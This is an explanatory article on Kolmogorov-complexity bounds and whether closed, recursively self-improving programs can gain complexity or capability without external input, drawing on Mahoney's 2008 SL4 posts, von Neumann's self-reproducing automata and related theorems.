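# Kolmogorov-complexity arguments that self-improving programs gain little without external input

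## What the arguments claim, and what Kolmogorov complexity measures

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Since at least 2008, people who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have used theorems about this quantity to claim that a program cannot improve itself much without outside data. They reason that anything such a program writes, including its own replacement, would contain little that was not in the program at the start.

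Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, made the argument on 15 June 2008 in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences. Mahoney (2008) wrote that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". Algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity. He added that an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent, or reliably test one, would already be that smart.

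RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improvement "recursive" only if the system also gets better at improving itself, which excludes software that just tunes its own settings. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) expected an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) gave the argument its familiar form. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

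Good's argument requires each machine to be able to build a better one. If a program can never write anything more complex than itself, and if more intelligence requires more complexity, even the first machine can't do this. An isolated AI would then have a limit set by its makers, which it could exceed only by taking in outside data. This would also matter for safety, because whether self-improvement can happen in isolation affects which precautions people can take with early systems, as Yampolskiy points out. However, both premises need much more support.

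Mahoney listed arguments on both sides and then asked whether anyone had a model of RSI, meaning a simulated world in which simple agents make themselves smarter. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and survive according to a fitness function they did not choose. He also ruled out simulations that give the agents information on how to improve. On 20 June he explained that agents "figuring it out for themselves" meant that only the parent has authority to judge its children. The theorems need the somewhat stricter condition that the program is closed, so that it receives no data or random bits from outside once it has started.

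One of the points he listed in favour of RSI illustrates how these arguments count information. He estimated that human genes hold about 10 million bits and that the brain they build can learn about a billion. Most of what the brain later knows comes in through the senses rather than from the genes, and a closed program has no senses.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program at all, given to it as a string of bits. Any general-purpose programming language defines one. Fix such a machine and name it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

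K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and halt. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The definition ignores running time and memory completely. A program that needs a trillion years to print x counts the same as one that needs a second.

Three strings, each a million bits long, illustrate what K measures. The first is a million zeros. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the number 1,000,000. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives log n + 2 log log n bits, plus a constant, as enough to specify a number n, with logarithms to base 2. For n = 1,000,000, the two logarithmic terms add up to about 29 bits.

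The second string is the first million binary digits of pi. These look patternless, and a file compressor such as gzip, which relies on repeated stretches, will not shorten them. But a short program can compute the digits of pi, so K is again the length of a small program plus the few bits that specify how many digits to output.

The third string consists of coin flips, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The proof is by counting. There are fewer than 2^m programs with fewer than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So of all the strings of length n, a fraction smaller than 2^−k have a program shorter than n − k bits. If n is a million and k is 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2008),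 in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that the overwhelming majority of strings are incompressible.

This is an odd meaning for the word "complexity." A million coin flips are useless and boring, but their Kolmogorov complexity is far higher than pi's. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that the Earth is also more complex than the universe. A program that prints the whole history of the universe must contain only the laws of physics, while one that prints just the Earth must also contain directions to the Earth. Similarly, a tiny program can print every million-bit string in turn, including the coin flips, but a program that prints one particular string and then stops usually has to be about a million bits long.

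The conditional complexity K(x | y) measures how much x adds to y. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a million coin flips and x is the same flips in reverse order, K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x | y) is only the length of a program that reverses a string. For self-improvement, y is the parent program and x is its successor.

If someone puts two programs end to end, the machine needs a way to tell where one stops and the other begins. The usual solution is to allow only a "prefix-free" set of programs, which mark their own end so that no program that halts is also the start of a longer one. A program that prints a string word for word must then include the string's length too. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) describes one way to do this: write the length in binary with a zero in front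 of every digit, then a 1 as an end-marker, then the string. This adds 41 bits for a million-bit string. With prefix-free programs, a program for y followed by a program that turns y into x is a program for x, and its length is the sum of their lengths. Some papers use the older "plain" complexity, which doesn't require programs to be prefix-free. According to Hutter, most variants agree to within a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

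The definition seems to depend on the choice of machine, and it does, but only by a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has a certain length. Someone who works in LISP can take that program and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java. The result is a LISP program for x, so

K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + length of the compiler,

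and the same argument works the other way round. The compiler has the same length whether x is ten bits or ten billion. This is the invariance theorem, and the constant is what the notation O(1) stands for.

The theorem leaves the size of the constant open, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov supposed that any "reasonable" choices of universal machine would differ by hundreds of bits and not tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* almost without ambiguity. But the theorem also allows unreasonable choices. An engineer could take any program and design a universal machine that has it built in and prints it on reading a single bit. On that machine, the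 program has a complexity of one. For this reason Grünwald and Vitányi regard a bare statement such as "K(a) = b" as not very meaningful, and the theory's content is mainly in how K grows as strings get longer. For self-improvement, this means that a theorem can establish something about a long chain of successor programs, but hardly anything about whether one particular program is too simple to be clever.

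No program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a billion bits or fewer. The second program consists of the program for K, a short loop, and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. Unless the program for K is very long, the total is far less than a billion bits. But the second program prints a string that, by construction, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K is too long, replacing a billion with a larger number gives the same contradiction. The argument comes from Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words", a phrase that defines the integer in ten.

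The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a mechanical search can find better bounds. At stage t, the search runs every program of up to t bits for t steps and records the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x. That length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, there is no way to tell when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet halt with x as its output. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that this is due to the halting problem, since ruling out the shorter programs can mean waiting forever. Until the search reaches K(x), an upper bound can be far too high. For example, gzip would give a bound of about a million bits for a million digits of pi, but their actual complexity is a tiny fraction of that.

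Computable lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, K, are much weaker than computable upper bounds. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove that if a computable function never exceeds K on any string, then it never exceeds some fixed number. So although a program can show that a string is simple by producing a short description of it, it has no general method for showing that a string is complex.

### Source text and function

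So far K applies to strings, and a program is a string, so K measures the complexity of its source text. People usually care more about the function the program computes from inputs to outputs, and the complexity of that function can differ greatly from the complexity of the source text.

Adding a comment that contains a million coin flips to a list-sorting program raises the complexity of its source text to about a million bits. The machine skips the comment, so the program still only sorts lists, which a short program does just as well. Marcus Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, defines the complexity of a function f as the length of the shortest program that gives f(x) for every input x. He warns against using the complexity of the source text instead, because the text includes everything, even dead code. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining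 AI* (2026) likewise defines the complexity of a function over all the programs that compute it.

A program's function is never more complex than its source text, up to a constant, because anyone who has the text can run it. An upper bound on the complexity of the text is therefore also an upper bound on the complexity of the function. But a rise in the complexity of the text does not imply any change in the function. An argument that starts from a theorem about strings and ends with a claim about abilities must therefore include a step from text to function, and that step is worth checking.

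The function's complexity is also harder to approximate. The search described above eventually finds a string's complexity, but Hutter notes that no algorithm even converges on a function's, because no program can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that this would require checking that a candidate agrees with the function on infinitely many inputs. Hutter instead counts only the programs that can be proved equivalent to the original. The length of the shortest of these can be approached from above, though it may be greater than the true minimum.

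Neither measure accounts for speed. Two programs that compute the same function have the same functional complexity even if one takes a second to answer and the other takes a century, yet most people would call the faster one more capable.

### Four separate limits

The theorems cited as obstacles to self-improvement involve at least four different claims, and one can apply to a program when the others don't. Writers on self-improvement tend to list these theorems together as if they were all obstacles to the same thing. Yampolskiy's survey, for example, puts the remark about Turing machines within two pages of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about itself.

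**What a program can write.** Mahoney's claim that a Turing machine cannot print a machine more complex than itself is false as he worded it. Peter de Blanc pointed out on the list that a machine could print a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy could do the same. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so at some point one must print a machine more complex than itself. McCabe (2008) accepted this in *Is there a model for RSI?* and gave the correct theorem, which is that the complexity of an output is at most that of the program plus that of its input plus a small constant, because the program and input together already describe the output. The theorem limits the complexity of strings, which doesn't measure ability. The source text of de Blanc's machines very slowly becomes more complex, but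 the machines get no better at anything.

One claim limits how much information a program can gain about the world. The measure is algorithmic mutual information, I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), where K(x, y) is the complexity of the two strings together. It measures how many bits shorter a description of y can be for someone who already has x. Let x be a program and y a map of the world's coastlines. The claim is that a closed program cannot increase its information about the coastlines by computation, apart from a small term. This does not limit the complexity of its output, since a program that may flip coins can produce arbitrarily complex output without gaining information about the coastlines.

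A predictor reads the start of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. Shane Legg claimed in a 2006 paper that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence up to a given complexity must itself have roughly that complexity. Mahoney cites the paper in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, while wondering how small a self-improving program could be. The claim applies only to predictors that can learn every such sequence; a predictor can be useless on most sequences and still do well on the ones it is given.

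**What a program can prove.** Chaitin showed in 1971 that if a formal theory's axioms are true and include basic arithmetic, there is a constant c such that the theory never proves "K(x) ≥ n" for any n above c. A formal theory here is a set of axioms and rules whose theorems a program can list one by one. Nearly all long strings are more complex than c. The limit applies only to proving complexity, so a program could write a successor whose complexity exceeds c without being able to prove that it had.

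Mahoney also claims that an agent able to build a smarter one would already be that smart. This claim does not mention complexity, and none of the four theorems implies it.

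## The limit on the complexity of what a program can write

Suppose that a program p takes no input, prints the text of another program q, and halts. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + O(1).

In its corrected form, Mahoney's claim about Turing machines is that if a program p prints q, then K(q) is at most K(p) plus a constant. The proof consists of building a short program for q. The shortest program that prints the text of p, called p*, has length K(p) by definition. A routine r, placed in front of p*, runs p*, treats the output as a program, runs that too, and prints the result. The combined program prints q, because p* prints p and p prints q. Its length is K(p) plus the length of r, so K(q) can't be larger than that. The length of r is a constant because the same routine works for every p and q.

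An even simpler bound is that K(q) can't exceed the length of p, since p itself prints q. But this bound is weak if p contains padding. Adding a million bits of blank space to p makes it a million bits longer but raises K(p) by a few dozen bits at most.

The theorem does not limit the length of q. A few lines of code can print a successor that carries a table of the first trillion primes. The successor fills a whole disk and can look up primes that its parent would have to compute, but its complexity is still tiny because a few lines of code produce it. The theorem also does not limit how far complexity can fall, since a very complex program can print a trivial one.

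If p also reads an input x, the bound becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + O(1).

To complete the proof, the routine recovers p from its shortest program, recovers x from its shortest program, and runs p on x. Because the programs are prefix-free, the machine can detect where the first one ends. With plain complexity, the description also has to mark that boundary. *Kolmogorov Complexity* (2002), an introductory chapter on the theory, sets a version of this as an exercise, in which the marker adds about twice the logarithm of the first part's complexity to the length.

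An input raises this limit by its complexity, not its length. A program that reads a billion zeros can gain only the few dozen bits needed to specify "a billion zeros", but one that reads a billion coin flips can gain about a billion bits.

### A chain of successors

Self-improvement involves many programs in a row. Let P_1 be the seed, P_2 the successor it writes, and so on up to P_n. Applying the output bound at every link gives

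K(P_n) ≤ K(P_1) + (n − 1)c,

where c is the length of the routine r. This leaves a lot of room. If c were 100 bits, a billion generations could add a hundred billion bits. For a seed of ten million bits, which is the figure Mahoney gave for human genes, that would be a ten-thousandfold increase.

However, this sum pays for the same routine a billion times, and a description of P_n needs it only once. The description can simply be "run the seed for n generations": start with P_1, run it until it prints its successor, run the successor until it prints the next one, and stop at program number n. That takes the seed, the number n, and a short loop, so

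K(P_n) ≤ K(P_1) + K(n) + O(1).

Both bounds are true, but the second is far tighter for long chains. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves the second bound for any system that moves from state to state by a fixed computable rule. The complexity of the state at time t is at most the complexity of the rule, plus that of the starting state, plus K(t), plus a constant. If the system also responds to an environment, the sum also includes the environment's complexity.

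How much can K(n) be? A program can specify any number n in about

log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + 1

bits. For n = 1,000,000,000, the terms are 29.9, 9.8 and 1, which makes roughly 41. The code behind the formula writes n in binary, which takes 30 digits. In front of that it writes the number 30, also in binary, so that the machine can tell how many digits to read. That takes five digits. In front of those it puts five ones and a zero, to show that the length has five digits. The total is 30 + 5 + 6 = 41.

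If the seed has 10,000,000 bits, the program it produces after a billion generations has a complexity of at most 10,000,041 bits, plus the constant. The extra 41 bits are about five characters of text. The constant may well be larger than that, but it doesn't grow with the number of generations. Even after 10^100 generations, the limit would be only about 350 bits above the seed, plus the constant. To gain another 10,000,000 bits, the chain would need to run for something like 2^10,000,000 generations, a number with about three million digits.

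Forty-one bits is only an upper bound for numbers of this size. A program can specify one billion in fewer bits, as ten to the ninth power. Most nearby numbers have no such short description and need close to 30 bits or more. The bound therefore rises and falls along the chain, and the billionth program may be simpler than the one before it.

One might suspect that the logarithmic term is an artefact of the proof and that a cleverer description would remove it. For a chain that never repeats a program, it is real. Anyone who has the seed and P_n can find n by running the chain from the start and counting until P_n appears. So P_n together with the seed determines n, just as n together with the seed determines P_n. Given the seed, the two carry the same information, up to a constant:

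K(P_n | P_1) = K(n | P_1) + O(1).

In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, then, the billionth program adds only its position in the sequence to what the seed contains. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use this counting argument to prove that, in any system that never repeats a state, K of the state at time t differs from K(t) by at most a constant that depends on the system but not on t. Since K(t) eventually exceeds any fixed number, so does the complexity of the states in an endless chain without repeats. De Blanc's machines form such a chain because their model numbers keep rising.

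Counting t in processor cycles instead of generations makes no real difference. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues consider the objection that logarithmic growth looks slow only because of the time unit, since one second might contain an exponential number of machine steps. But if a program can convert one unit into the other, K(t) changes by at most a constant.

The same logarithm appears in physics. *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity* (2017) notes that the Kolmogorov complexity of a quantum state evolving under a fixed law generally grows like log t at intermediate times, because a description of the state has to include how long it has evolved. *Causality* (2016) treats a closed physical system as a string that a Turing machine updates. If the machine is deterministic, complexity rises at most logarithmically with time, and because the physical evolution is reversible, complexity also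 falls at most logarithmically. Chains of programs have no such limit on how fast complexity can fall, because a program can print a much simpler successor from which the parent can't be reconstructed.

Mahoney's formal model of self-improving programs has a logarithmic limit of the same kind.

### Programs that stop themselves

If someone watches a chain run and switches it off at generation n = 734,198,265, their choice of when to stop adds the 41 bits. The logarithmic term vanishes if the program stops by itself, because nobody needs to supply n.

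To see why, attach a step counter to a program and print the count when the program halts. The program plus the counter is a description of the halting time, so the halting time is at most a constant more complex than the program. A short program can run for an enormous number of steps before it halts, but the number can't be a patternless one. The same reasoning applies to a chain that stops at the first successor to meet some condition, such as solving 90 of 100 listed problems within a minute each. If D is a program that checks the condition, then

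K(P_stop) ≤ K(P_1) + K(D) + O(1),

however many generations it took. If the seed already contains D, even that term disappears into K(P_1).

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a program that defines an artificial biology with its own genes and simulates 10^44 competing organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth. After a preset number of generations, the program prints the organism with the highest score. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the code specifying the tournament and the scoring rule (up to an additive constant), because that code already describes the winner.

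A description of an arbitrary organism from the same simulation would have to include the organism's number, which takes about 162 bits by the formula above if the number is around 10^44. The winner's description can omit these bits because the scoring rule picks out the winner.

Yudkowsky concludes that "no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity", except in systems with a source of true randomness. This is correct up to a constant for a program that halts by its own rule and prints a result. A program that is still running needs a second exception, because its state can gain up to K(t) bits, where t is the elapsed time, and this gain can be significant if the run is long enough. For example, a tiny program can count through every million-bit number and then print a single zero. For most of the run, its counter holds a number that takes close to a million bits to describe.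 *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (Adriaans, 2019) makes the general point that a computation can be much more complex partway through than its output is at the end.

The stopping rule must also be one that a program can check. For example, a short program can keep a million-bit string in memory as its candidate while it runs all programs of fewer than a million bits side by side. Whenever one of them prints the candidate, the short program moves on to the next million-bit string that none of them has printed so far. There are fewer of these programs than million-bit strings, so the candidate eventually stops changing, and the short program then holds a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. The rule "stop when the candidate will never change again" is well defined and picks out a string far more complex than the program. But no short program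 can apply it, because it would then print a string that no short program can print. The time term accounts for the difference in complexity between the program and the string. Running the short program for enough steps and then stopping it yields the final candidate, so any sufficient number of steps must itself take nearly a million bits to describe. The candidate therefore settles later than step 2^1,000,000, and even later than step 2^(2^1,000,000), because a short program can print either number.

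### Random bits and parts of outputs

A program that can flip coins can raise its complexity without limit. If it prints a million flips, the output is almost certainly incompressible, and knowing the program's text barely helps to describe it. *Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that the counting argument for incompressible strings also holds for K(x | y), whatever the background information y, which here is the program's text.

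Adriaans compares how fast a program can gain complexity by counting and by flipping coins. Counting takes around 2^c steps to reach a complexity of c bits, while coin flips can reach it in c steps. In the chain with a seed of ten million bits, a billion generations of pure computation add at most 41 bits plus a constant. If each generation also flips one coin and writes the result into its successor, they add about a billion bits, a hundred times the complexity of the seed.

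Coin flips don't break the output bound, because they are an input x and the formula already includes K(x). But a program that uses them doesn't count as closed, so it matters where a program's "random" numbers come from. Most software gets them from a generator, a short program that expands a starting number into a long sequence that looks patternless. A 64-bit starting number can contribute little more than 64 bits, however long the sequence is, and it contributes nothing new if the programmer wrote it into the source code. Electrical noise in a circuit would count as outside input.

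Random changes raise a system's K faster than purposeful ones, which is one sign that high complexity is not the same as high capability. Yudkowsky imagines someone making a few million random changes to the biology in the simulated tournament. The system's complexity rises sharply because an exact description must now list the changes. But if the changes follow a compact criterion, the description can state the criterion instead of the list.

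A different kind of apparent exception comes from taking a piece of an output. The planet that is more complex than its universe is one case, and Yudkowsky gives another in the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a very simple equation defines. One particular swirl in it can be more complex than the whole set, because a description has to give the equation and then also say where to look. In general, if p prints a long string and q is the stretch of it that starts at position i and has length m, then

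K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(i) + K(m) + O(1).

The extra complexity is in specifying which output to use. A parent that prints every million-bit program in turn will print any brilliant successor of that length. But the successor's position in the list is typically a million-bit number, so specifying it takes as many bits as writing out the successor itself.

If the parent chooses from the list by its own test, the choice adds no information, for the same reason as in the tournament. But if a person chooses, the choice is outside data. Picking one of 1,024 candidates supplies up to 10 bits, so a person who does this in each of a million generations can supply ten million bits, enough to double the complexity of the seed in the example. A setup in which people only choose the best successor is therefore not closed, even if the programs write all the code.

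### Self-printing programs and von Neumann's threshold

The output bound allows a program to print another program as complex as itself. A quine does this by printing its own source text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a quine in Python that is a single line of about fifty characters. A chain of successors therefore need not become simpler with each generation, as it would if every program had to contain both its full output and the instructions for printing it.

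A quine consists of a template for the whole program, with a gap in it, and an instruction to print the template with the gap filled by the template itself. Because the program uses the template twice, once as something to follow and once as something to copy, it never has to contain a complete copy of itself.

The second recursion theorem, by the logician Stephen Kleene, makes this much more general. For any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns each program x into one that prints x, then e prints its own text. If f turns x into a program that prints x with one line changed, then e prints an edited version of itself. De Blanc's machines are of this kind. A seed can therefore work from its own full source text when it writes a successor, without being given a copy.

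Zhang and colleagues point out that such a program grows at double the rate, because every new function has to appear both in the working part and in the description. This doubles its length but not its Kolmogorov complexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that for any string w, writing it twice adds at most a constant:

K(ww) ≤ K(w) + O(1).

The program for w only needs an extra instruction to print the result again.

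The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a physical version in the late 1940s, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complicated forms. He imagined an automaton floating in a container with an unlimited supply of elementary parts. It has three components: a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller that operates both. The tape describes all three. The controller uses the copier to duplicate the tape, uses the constructor to build a new automaton from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new automaton, which can then do the same.

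From this, von Neumann concluded that an automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only less complicated automata. Above that threshold, an automaton can make others as complicated as itself or more so, and he wrote that the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". This seems to contradict the output bound, which holds for programs of every size.

Von Neumann, however, meant something different by "complication", which Zhang and colleagues quote him describing as "the potentiality to do things". He explained that he was thinking about how involved an object's purposive operations are, rather than the object itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-20th century, describes him as interested in self-reproduction and evolution mainly as a way to get complex automata that could solve real scientific and engineering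 problems. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of an object's description, so an automaton could pass von Neumann's test by building another that does far more than it can, with hardly any change in K.

His design also allows K itself to rise. Someone can add a fourth module to the automaton and describe it on the tape. If a random disturbance then alters that part of the tape, the offspring inherit the change and still reproduce, whereas damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves them sterile. Useful changes can accumulate over many generations. But the disturbances come from outside, so they count as random input, and the bound that includes K(x) covers them.

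Zhang and colleagues propose quantifying von Neumann's threshold as the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton, which is the length of the shortest description of anything that reproduces itself. This length is a definite number once the machine or the set of parts is fixed, but it is less informative than von Neumann's threshold sounds. In Python it is at most about fifty characters, and nearly every useful program is longer. Exceeding the minimum also doesn't make a program able to reproduce, since a record of a million coin flips is far longer and reproduces nothing. Whether a program can reproduce depends mostly on von Neumann's condition that the process be properly arranged, which a length can't express.

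The paper's argument about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, doesn't rely on the number or assume that Kolmogorov complexity gives a single scale or threshold for such models. The paper conjectures that a system can keep modifying itself only if it can simulate its own operation from an adequate description of itself and then change that description. It presents this as a necessary condition within its formal model, but one that doesn't guarantee that performance will keep rising.

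## Mahoney's model of self-improving programs and its logarithmic bound

Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list for a model of self-improvement in June 2008. In September he sent the list his own model in a draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, along with a program he described as "rather trivial". His message opened the thread *A model of RSI* (2008), where a list member who signed as Denis soon objected to the definitions. The paper's two main results are that self-improving programs exist and that their complexity grows at most logarithmically with the number of generations.

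### The definitions

In this model, a program's possible outputs are the natural numbers, and a goal is a function G that gives each one a score. The simplest example is the identity goal, G(n) = n, under which bigger outputs are better.

A program P receives a number t as input and has t steps in which to run. P(t) is the number it prints, or 0 if it has not halted by then. As Yampolskiy sets out the definitions, P has goal G at time t if

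- G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for at least one t′ > t, and
- G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every t′ > t.

More time never lowers the score, and enough extra time always raises it. Yampolskiy adds that the score of a program with a goal increases without a maximum for t > C, but C appears nowhere else. Presumably P has the goal if both conditions hold at every t above some fixed number C. P could then score poorly at small values of t, when it may not have time to finish, and still have the goal.

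This is a weak definition of a goal, because a program that prints t has the identity goal even if nothing in its text refers to G. It also has the goals n², n³ and every other increasing function of n.

Mahoney next defines what it means for a program Q to improve on P. Both must have goal G (the transcription has "goal Q", an obvious slip), and there must be some t at which Q scores higher than P. The third condition, as Yampolskiy gives it, is that no such t exists, which contradicts the second. It also mentions a later time t′ without using it. Yampolskiy's shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, has the same clause. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, reuses the definitions that follow this one but doesn't restate it.

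The faulty clause was most likely meant to say that Q scores higher than P at some t, and that P does not score higher than Q at any later t′. This reading swaps P and Q in the clause and makes use of t′. A stricter possible reading is that P never scores higher than Q at any t. On the more likely reading, Q can improve on P by scoring higher at a single value of t and tying with it from then on.

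An improving sequence is an infinite list of programs P_1, P_2, … in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney also allows −1 as a special input for getting a program's successor. P_1 is a recursively self-improving program if P_i(−1) = P_{i+1} for every i and the resulting sequence is improving. The time limit presumably doesn't apply to this input, since no program can run for minus one steps.

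### A program that meets them

Take the identity goal and let P_i be a program with these instructions, where i stands for an actual number:

*On input t, print t + i. On input −1, print this whole text with i + 1 in place of i.*

A program can print an edited copy of its own text by the quine construction, so P_1 writes P_2, P_2 writes P_3, and so on. These are de Blanc's machines, except that each one adds its model number to its output.

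The t in "t + i" is necessary because a program that always printed i would never score above i, and so would not have the goal.

Because of the step limit, a later program can score lower than an earlier one at some values of t. Suppose P_i needs 1,000 steps plus another 10 for each binary digit of t and of i. At t = 2,000, which has 11 binary digits, P_1 finishes in time and scores 2,001. The millionth program finishes after 1,310 steps and scores 1,002,000. But at t = 1,200, P_1 scores 1,201 and the millionth program scores 0, because it again needs 1,310 steps and runs out of time.

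Each program has the goal, because the time it needs grows only with the number of digits in t. Beyond some point it therefore always finishes, and its score rises by one whenever t does. Each program also improves on the one before, at least on the likelier reading. The hardest cases are those where i gains a digit. P_128 needs ten more steps than P_127, so for the ten values of t from 1,180 to 1,189, P_127 has an answer and P_128 has none. From t = 1,190 onwards, P_128 always scores one higher. On the stricter reading, those ten values would disqualify the example, and it would need a more careful program.

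At a fixed time limit t, this "improving" sequence eventually gets worse. With t = 1,200, the score rises to 1,711 at generation 511 and is 0 from generation 512 onwards. More careful programming could avoid the collapse, but the score still could not rise forever. A machine that writes one binary digit per step can't print a number of 2^t or more in t steps, so the identity goal has a maximum score at each t. Mahoney's definition of improvement concerns what happens as t grows without limit, which is not what someone with a fixed amount of computing time wants.

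### The bound

The second result is that the complexity of P_n is O(log n). It is the chain bound from the previous section, applied to programs that receive the input −1:

K(P_n) ≤ K(P_1) + K(n) + O(1) ≤ log n + 2 log log n + constant,

where the last constant includes K(P_1). Writing this as O(log n) hides the seed, which may be far more complex than anything the logarithm adds. In the example, which never repeats a program, K(P_n) is also at least K(n) minus a constant.

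This proof doesn't use the goal or the fact that the programs improve, so the same bound holds for a chain of programs that get steadily worse, and for one whose programs only count.

Yampolskiy reports the result as implying that self-improving programs are possible in theory but could gain only very limited knowledge in practice. This reading can be tested on the example, where the score at any sufficiently large t rises by 999,999,999 between the first program and the billionth, while K rises by at most 41 bits plus a constant.

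If one instruction is changed so that P_i prints t in binary followed by i zeros, the program multiplies t by 2^i. Given enough time, the billionth program prints a number with a billion more binary digits than t has. If the programs are left as they were and the goal is changed to G(n) = 1 − 1/(n + 1), the sequence still improves forever by Mahoney's definition, because its scores have no maximum, even though they all stay below 1. The original sequence and both variants satisfy the same logarithmic bound on K, so the bound allows the score to grow quickly but doesn't guarantee any worthwhile growth.

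Reddy mentions a more substantial goal than adding a bigger number to t, which is to find large primes within t steps. The score is the number printed if it is prime and 0 if it isn't. Reddy suggests that a program could vary its own source code and test whether the changes find larger primes. Suppose that the seed checks for primes by trial division, and that after many generations the search finds one of today's fast primality tests. With a trillion divisions, the seed can check a number of about 24 digits, while the successor can test numbers of several hundred digits in a similar number of steps. The successor's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the seed's by at most K(n) plus a constant, because the seed and the generation number n determine the successor.

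Whether the successor has gained "knowledge" depends on what the word means. If it means information that the seed didn't already determine, Yampolskiy's reading is right, and the successor adds only its place in the sequence. But most people would say that a closed program that starts with the rules of chess and reaches championship strength by playing itself has learned a lot of chess. By that definition it has learned almost nothing, because a short program could work out every perfect move from the rules, given enough time.

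McCabe had made a similar point on the list in June, before the paper existed. He wrote that a billion PCs probably have a Kolmogorov complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but that nobody would conclude the same about their usefulness. If the machines are identical, the difference in complexity is far smaller than he allowed, because the instruction to make a billion copies adds at most the same 41 bits, plus a constant.

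### Objections on the list

Denis argued that a program gains little by rewriting itself. A universal machine keeps program and data in the same memory, with no essential difference between them. A program that overwrites part of its own text gains only the use of those memory cells, a fixed amount that stops mattering as the task grows. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs. The usual program for it keeps a list of pending moves, called a stack. Someone watching only the stack might think they were seeing a program constantly rewrite itself, but the program that solves the puzzle never changes.

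The next day, Mahoney conceded that on his definitions a self-improving program is no different from a simple program with a goal, one whose output would score higher if it had more time. In an example like his own, a program that prints t² never modifies itself, yet it eventually beats every program in the chain. It beats the millionth, for instance, because t² is greater than t + 1,000,000 for every t above 1,000. More generally, a fixed program can hold the whole chain as data and run any program in it.

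Mahoney then tried to clarify what he meant by self-improvement. He said it might include writing books on how to write books, using computers to design faster computers, and genetically engineering humans for larger brains. He excluded machine learning, education, evolution and economic development. Self-improvement, as he meant it, uses no external information that was unavailable at the start, so the agents must know what the goal is, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress towards it. In the cases he excluded, he said, the agents and the system have different goals. Evolution, for instance, "aims" at reproductive fitness, while the animals want to eat and have sex.

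But this combines two tests, a shared goal and no outside information, which can give different results for items on Mahoney's own list. A person who engineers larger brains may share the goal of the whole project but will need many facts about biology that weren't available at the start. The chain in the example, by contrast, uses no outside information, but its programs never compute G or test a successor. Whoever wrote the template knew that i + 1 would do better than i and built that in. So the model also doesn't satisfy Mahoney's original request for agents that work out for themselves how to improve.

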